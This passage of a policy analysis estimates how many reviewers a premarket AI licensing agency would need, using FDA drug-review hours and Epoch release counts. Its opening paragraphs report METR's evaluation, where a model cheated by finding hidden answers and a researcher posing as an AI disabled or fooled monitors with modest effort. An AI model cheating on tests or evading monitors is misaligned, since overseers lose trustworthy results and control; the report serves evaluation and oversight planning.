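All three readings come from the same tests, and the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. By contrast, reclassifying one patient in the vimseltinib trial couldn't have turned a moderate result into an extraordinary one.

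A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, which supports counting the run as a failure, the treatment that gives the lowest figure. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and finding a hidden answer is a skill that matters for security. Excluding cheating runs avoids assuming either success or failure, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the confidence interval is very wide.

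A computer can produce all three numbers in moments, but METR's staff had to decide how far to trust them. They concluded that none was a robust measurement, so they relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. They judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks, and they did not think it could fully automate AI research. Another group might have weighed the same evidence differently, so a regulator has reason to have a second expert review the judgement, as the FDA does.

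Evaluators who want to save hours by relying on automated monitoring for misbehaviour first have to spend some hours trying to defeat it, and should repeat the test when a more capable model arrives. In one exercise, a METR researcher played an AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attempt, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to defeat them. That conclusion depends on the monitors being able to see a model's reasoning.

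## How many reviewers would premarket evaluation of frontier models need?

An agency that had to approve frontier models before release could estimate its staff with a short formula:

Staff = (N × H + U × h) ÷ W + S

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Major releases in a year, each needing a full review |
| H | Direct reviewer hours for each major release |
| U | Updates in a year |
| h | Direct reviewer hours for each update |
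| W | Hours a year that one person can spend on reviews |
| S | People who work on methods, monitoring and policy, whatever the number of releases |

No published averages exist for frontier models, so H and h here come mostly from drug review. Every staff number below is therefore what the agency would need if evaluating a model took as long as reviewing a drug.

In the results, W is the FDA's 2,080 paid hours per FTE unless the text gives another figure. If leave, training and other internal duties take twelve weeks a year, 1,600 hours remain, and the agency needs 30 percent more reviewers than it would at 2,080 hours.

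### Counting releases

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a table of models with their developers and release dates. Epoch also scores many of them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks.

The count below covers the scored models that nine developers released from July 2025 to June 2026. A new version number, such as GPT-5.5 after GPT-5.4, counts as a major release. Another size or later edition under the same number, such as GPT-5.4 mini, counts as a variant.

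| Developer | New version numbers | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (China) | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 34 | 22 |

These are minimum figures, because Epoch doesn't score every model it lists. Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that revived the licensing debate, has no score, so it isn't counted.

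Version numbers would be a poor legal test of whether a model needs a full review. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 eight weeks later. Opus scored higher, but it counts as a variant here because it has the same version number. If approval were legally required, a developer could avoid a full review by giving a new model an old number.

One way to apply David Sacks's step-change test is to count only models that scored higher than every earlier one. By Epoch's scores, seven models did so in the same twelve months, six from OpenAI and one from Google. None of Anthropic's nine scored models did, although Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points. A general index is also a weak guide to any one danger, since a model can improve sharply at hacking while its overall score rises only a little.

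The five American developers account for 19 of the 34 new version numbers. A US agency might still want to examine the Chinese models, but anyone can download many of them, so refusing approval would have less effect. The main example uses 30 major releases a year, a round number between 19 and 34.

### Thirty reviews at the FDA's rates

The staff needed for 30 releases varies elevenfold depending on which of the FDA's averages the agency borrows.

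| FDA work counted for each original application | Hours per release | FTEs for 30 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct review | 5,000 | 72 |
| Direct review, with a share of leave, training, policy and other work | 13,100 | 189 |
| Whole drug review programme | 54,900 | 790 |

The first figure is too low for a real agency because it covers only direct work. The last is probably too high. An AI agency would monitor a handful of developers, while the FDA oversees thousands of experimental drugs, and the AI agency's monitoring wouldn't grow each time a developer released a model.

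The estimate of 72 FTEs does not include reviewing updates. If each of the 30 models had five updates a year, there would be 150 updates to review. At 74 hours each, the FDA's average for a manufacturing supplement, they would require five more FTEs. At 741 hours each, the average for an efficacy supplement, they would require 53 more. If every update needed a full review, they would require about 360 more.

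The number of updates may also be harder to forecast than the number of new models. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* shows that companies filed 1,667 manufacturing supplements requiring prior approval in fiscal 2025, a third more than the average of 1,250 over the previous five years. If each took 74 hours to review, the increase would require about 15 FTEs.

The FDA gives itself four months to act on such a supplement. AI developers would object to waiting that long for a minor change. An agency that promised an answer in days would need staff free whenever an update arrived.

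### Hours matter more than releases

Doubling the number of releases would increase the number of reviewers needed as much as doubling the hours for each release, but we know the number of releases much better. The columns in the next table run from the seven models that took the lead to all 56 scored releases. The rows use three drug figures and one from AI. The AI figure is the 20,800 paid hours that five projects the size of Apollo Research's at OpenAI would take, with one project for each of five kinds of risk.

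| Hours per release | 7 releases | 19 releases | 30 releases | 56 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 741 (efficacy supplement) | 2 | 7 | 11 | 20 |
| 5,000 (original application) | 17 | 46 | 72 | 135 |
| 20,800 (five projects like Apollo's) | 70 | 190 | 300 | 560 |
| 54,900 (whole FDA programme) | 185 | 501 | 792 | 1,478 |

From left to right, the staff needed rises eightfold. From top to bottom it rises 74-fold.

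The extremes are unlikely, though a 741-hour review might suit a model that evaluators already knew well, from a developer that had run its own tests to an agreed standard. Both middle rows are defensible, but one requires four times as many staff as the other. A government would improve its estimate more by timing its first few assessments than by refining its count of releases.

The definition of a major release comes next in importance, because it decides how many models get the expensive kind of review. Take the 56 scored releases and the FDA's rates:

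| Rule | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Full review of the 7 models that took the lead, and a 74-hour check of the other 49 | 19 |
| Full review of the 34 new version numbers, and a 741-hour review of the 22 variants | 90 |
| Full review of all 56 | 135 |

The developers release the same models under all three rules. The first rule takes little reviewer time because it relies on a 74-hour check to catch a dangerous model that didn't top a general index. Mythos Preview suggests that the check might miss such a model.

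The number of reviews would grow much faster if premarket evaluation covered finished applications, as the AI Now Institute prefers, instead of the underlying models. The FDA authorised 335 medical devices containing AI in 2025. If an AI agency reviewed that many applications at 741 hours each, it would need 119 FTEs, and at 5,000 hours each it would need 805. Medicine is only one field, so an agency that evaluated high-risk applications in general could receive far more than 335.

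### People who don't review releases

Some of the agency's staff would have to develop tests, monitor developers between releases, write rules and deal with legal challenges. The formula accounts for these staff in S, the input with the least evidence behind it.

Monitoring is the easiest part to estimate. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. If the agency kept a team of that size at each of the five American developers, it would need 30 people. The last staffing row in the table below, which covers methods, policy, legal work and management, is a guess. The example uses 1,600 working hours to allow for leave and training, and splits the 150 updates into 20 variants and 130 smaller changes.

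| Work | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| New models | 30 × 5,000 ÷ 1,600 | 94 |
| Variants | 20 × 741 ÷ 1,600 | 9 |
| Smaller updates | 130 × 74 ÷ 1,600 | 6 |
| Monitoring | 5 developers × 6 | 30 |
| Methods, policy, legal work and management | Assumed | 60 |
| Total | | 199 |

FDA records provide a check on that guess. In the agency's prescription drug programme, the two review centers pay for about 2.6 hours of staff time for every hour of direct review. Applying that ratio to the same reviews and updates gives 221 people.

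The FDA's programme for biosimilars, close copies of existing biological drugs, may be a better comparison because it is smaller and newer. Eastern Research Group reports that the drug center's staff recorded 482,678 hours on it in fiscal 2024, or 232 FTEs, which is about the size of the AI agency in the example. Over five years, only 27 percent of the programme's hours went to direct work on submissions and meetings, so each hour of direct work required about 3.7 hours of staff time in total. At that ratio, the AI agency would need 308 people.

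The ratio may be higher for a small programme because it has to spread its guidance and research over few applications. An AI agency would probably face the same problem, and it would have more basic methods to develop. So if a model takes as long to review as an average drug application, the agency would plausibly need 200 to 310 people in total.

An agency might not be able to hire that many people even if it had the money. FDA managers usually cut the number of extra people that the agency's staffing formula calls for. Eastern Research Group lists eight results from the formula for the two centers in fiscal 2021 to 2024. Managers cut seven of them by between 23 and 95 percent and rounded the eighth up from 9.4 people to 10.

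A new AI agency would also lack the FDA's years of timesheets, so it would base its first budget on borrowed figures like the ones above. It could replace those figures fairly soon if its staff recorded their hours by model and type of work from the first day.

### Four weeks or eight months

A faster review needs more people at once, as reviews under the FDA's vouchers do. A 5,000-hour review takes between three and four people working for eight months, the FDA's timetable for a priority review of a novel drug. Finishing it in four weeks takes about 31 people.

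If releases arrived evenly, the agency could manage with the same 72 FTEs whether each review took eight months or four weeks. At any time, 20 of the year's 30 reviews would be open with the eight-month period, compared with only two or three with the four-week period.

Frontier models aren't released at an even pace. By Epoch's dates, none of the five American developers released a model with a new version number in January 2026, but four of them released one within 16 days in April. Meta's Muse Spark came out on the 8th, Claude Opus 4.7 on the 16th, Grok 4.3 on the 17th and GPT-5.5 on the 23rd. If the agency had started each review four weeks before the release date, all four reviews would have overlapped.

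The next table applies this to the year's 19 American releases, assuming each took 5,000 hours to review, spread evenly over the time allowed. The total work in every row is 46 FTEs.

| Time allowed for each review | People on one review | Most reviews open at once | People needed at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 31 | 4 | 125 |
| 90 days | 10 | 8 | 78 |
| 8 months | 3.6 | 14 | 50 |

An agency with eight months for each review could staff for little more than the average workload. An agency with four weeks would need almost three times the average number of reviewers at the peak, and many of them would have no release to review at other times. They could build tests or monitor developers in the quiet months if they had the skills for both. The cut from 90 days to 30 in President Trump's executive order would therefore have required more reviewers if the government had had to finish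 a full review in that time.

Thirty-one people may also be too few for a four-week review. Evaluators must run the tests before they can read the model's transcripts, and read the transcripts before they can write a judgement, so some of the 31 would spend part of the month waiting for the others.

Developers would nevertheless push for the shorter wait. Epoch found that 17 models took the lead on its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model stayed there for about seven weeks. An eight-month review lasts about five times as long.

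OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro on 7 October 2025, with a score of 150. If the model had instead entered an eight-month review that day, the decision would have been due in early June 2026. By then, five later models had taken the lead in turn, and the last of them, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.

That comparison exaggerates the harm to OpenAI, because the later American models would have had to wait for reviews too. But developers outside the agency's reach could have released their models without waiting. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored slightly higher than GPT-5 Pro and came out on 7 April 2026, when GPT-5 Pro would still have had two months of review left.

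The count of 17 also overstates the competition. Epoch counts any increase as a new lead, even one within the margin of error, and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by only half a point. Many of the changes were between models from the same company. Of the seven in the year to June 2026, five replaced one OpenAI model with another. OpenAI would lose less from a slow review if the new model's main rival was OpenAI's previous one.

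New leading models now arrive more often and improve less on their predecessors, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. That supports treating some of them as updates. If a 741-hour review were enough for a small improvement, five people at the agency could finish it in four weeks.

### Present staff and published estimates

CAISI, the US testing body, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI began in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), so 40 evaluations is roughly 20 a year.

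CAISI's larger reported budget, $15 million, would pay for 44 people at the FDA's cost per FTE. If all 44 had worked only on these evaluations for two years, each evaluation would have taken about 4,600 paid hours, which is a rough upper estimate. The FDA's average original application takes about 13,100 paid hours.

The true figure for CAISI is probably well below 4,600, because its staff also do research and write guidance, and it has to pay for computing. But experts from other agencies take part in some evaluations, and their hours would add to the figure. An evaluation may also cover only one or two dangers. CAISI can't refuse approval, so its findings don't have to survive a developer's appeal.

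To reach 200 people, CAISI would need more than four times the 44 staff its budget might support. It couldn't close the gap by recruiting from its counterparts abroad, because the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff, the EU's AI safety unit and a 44-person CAISI would total only roughly 185 people, and each government needs its own staff. Some recruits would also need security clearance, since CAISI's work can take place in classified settings.

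At about $341,000 per FTE, the FDA's higher cost figure, 200 to 310 people would cost between $68 million and $106 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have raised CAISI's funding to $100 million, a reasonable figure if a model takes about as long to review as a drug. The staffing estimate excludes computing and any extra pay needed to compete with AI developers.

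There are few published estimates of the staff an AI regulator would need, and they tend to give only totals. To test them, the table calculates hours per release by dividing each organisation's paid hours by 30 releases, assuming its staff did no other work.

| Published figure | Staff | Paid hours per release |
|---|---|---|
| EU safety and compliance units, if all the planned posts are filled | 111 | 7,700 |
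| Pour Demain's recommendation for supervising general-purpose models in the EU | 160 | 11,100 |
| Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a comparison used by the Ada Lovelace Institute | 700 | 48,500 |
| Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, another of the institute's comparisons | 1,000 | 69,300 |

The 160 people Pour Demain recommends would have slightly fewer hours per release than the 13,100 the FDA spends on an average application, including its share of other work. The recommendation therefore looks sensible, even a little low, for an agency that had to approve every release. But the AI Office can choose which models to examine, so 160 people could study a few models in much greater depth.

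The Ada Lovelace Institute's comparisons, which it offered without calculating the workload, imply a far larger organisation. They work out to between 48,500 and 69,300 paid hours per release, a range that includes the 54,900 hours of the FDA's whole drug programme. An agency of that size would make sense if it oversaw model development as closely as the FDA oversees drug trials, or if it also had to approve the applications that companies build on those models. If it only did 30 model reviews, each taking about as many hours as a drug review, it would have several times the staff it needed.
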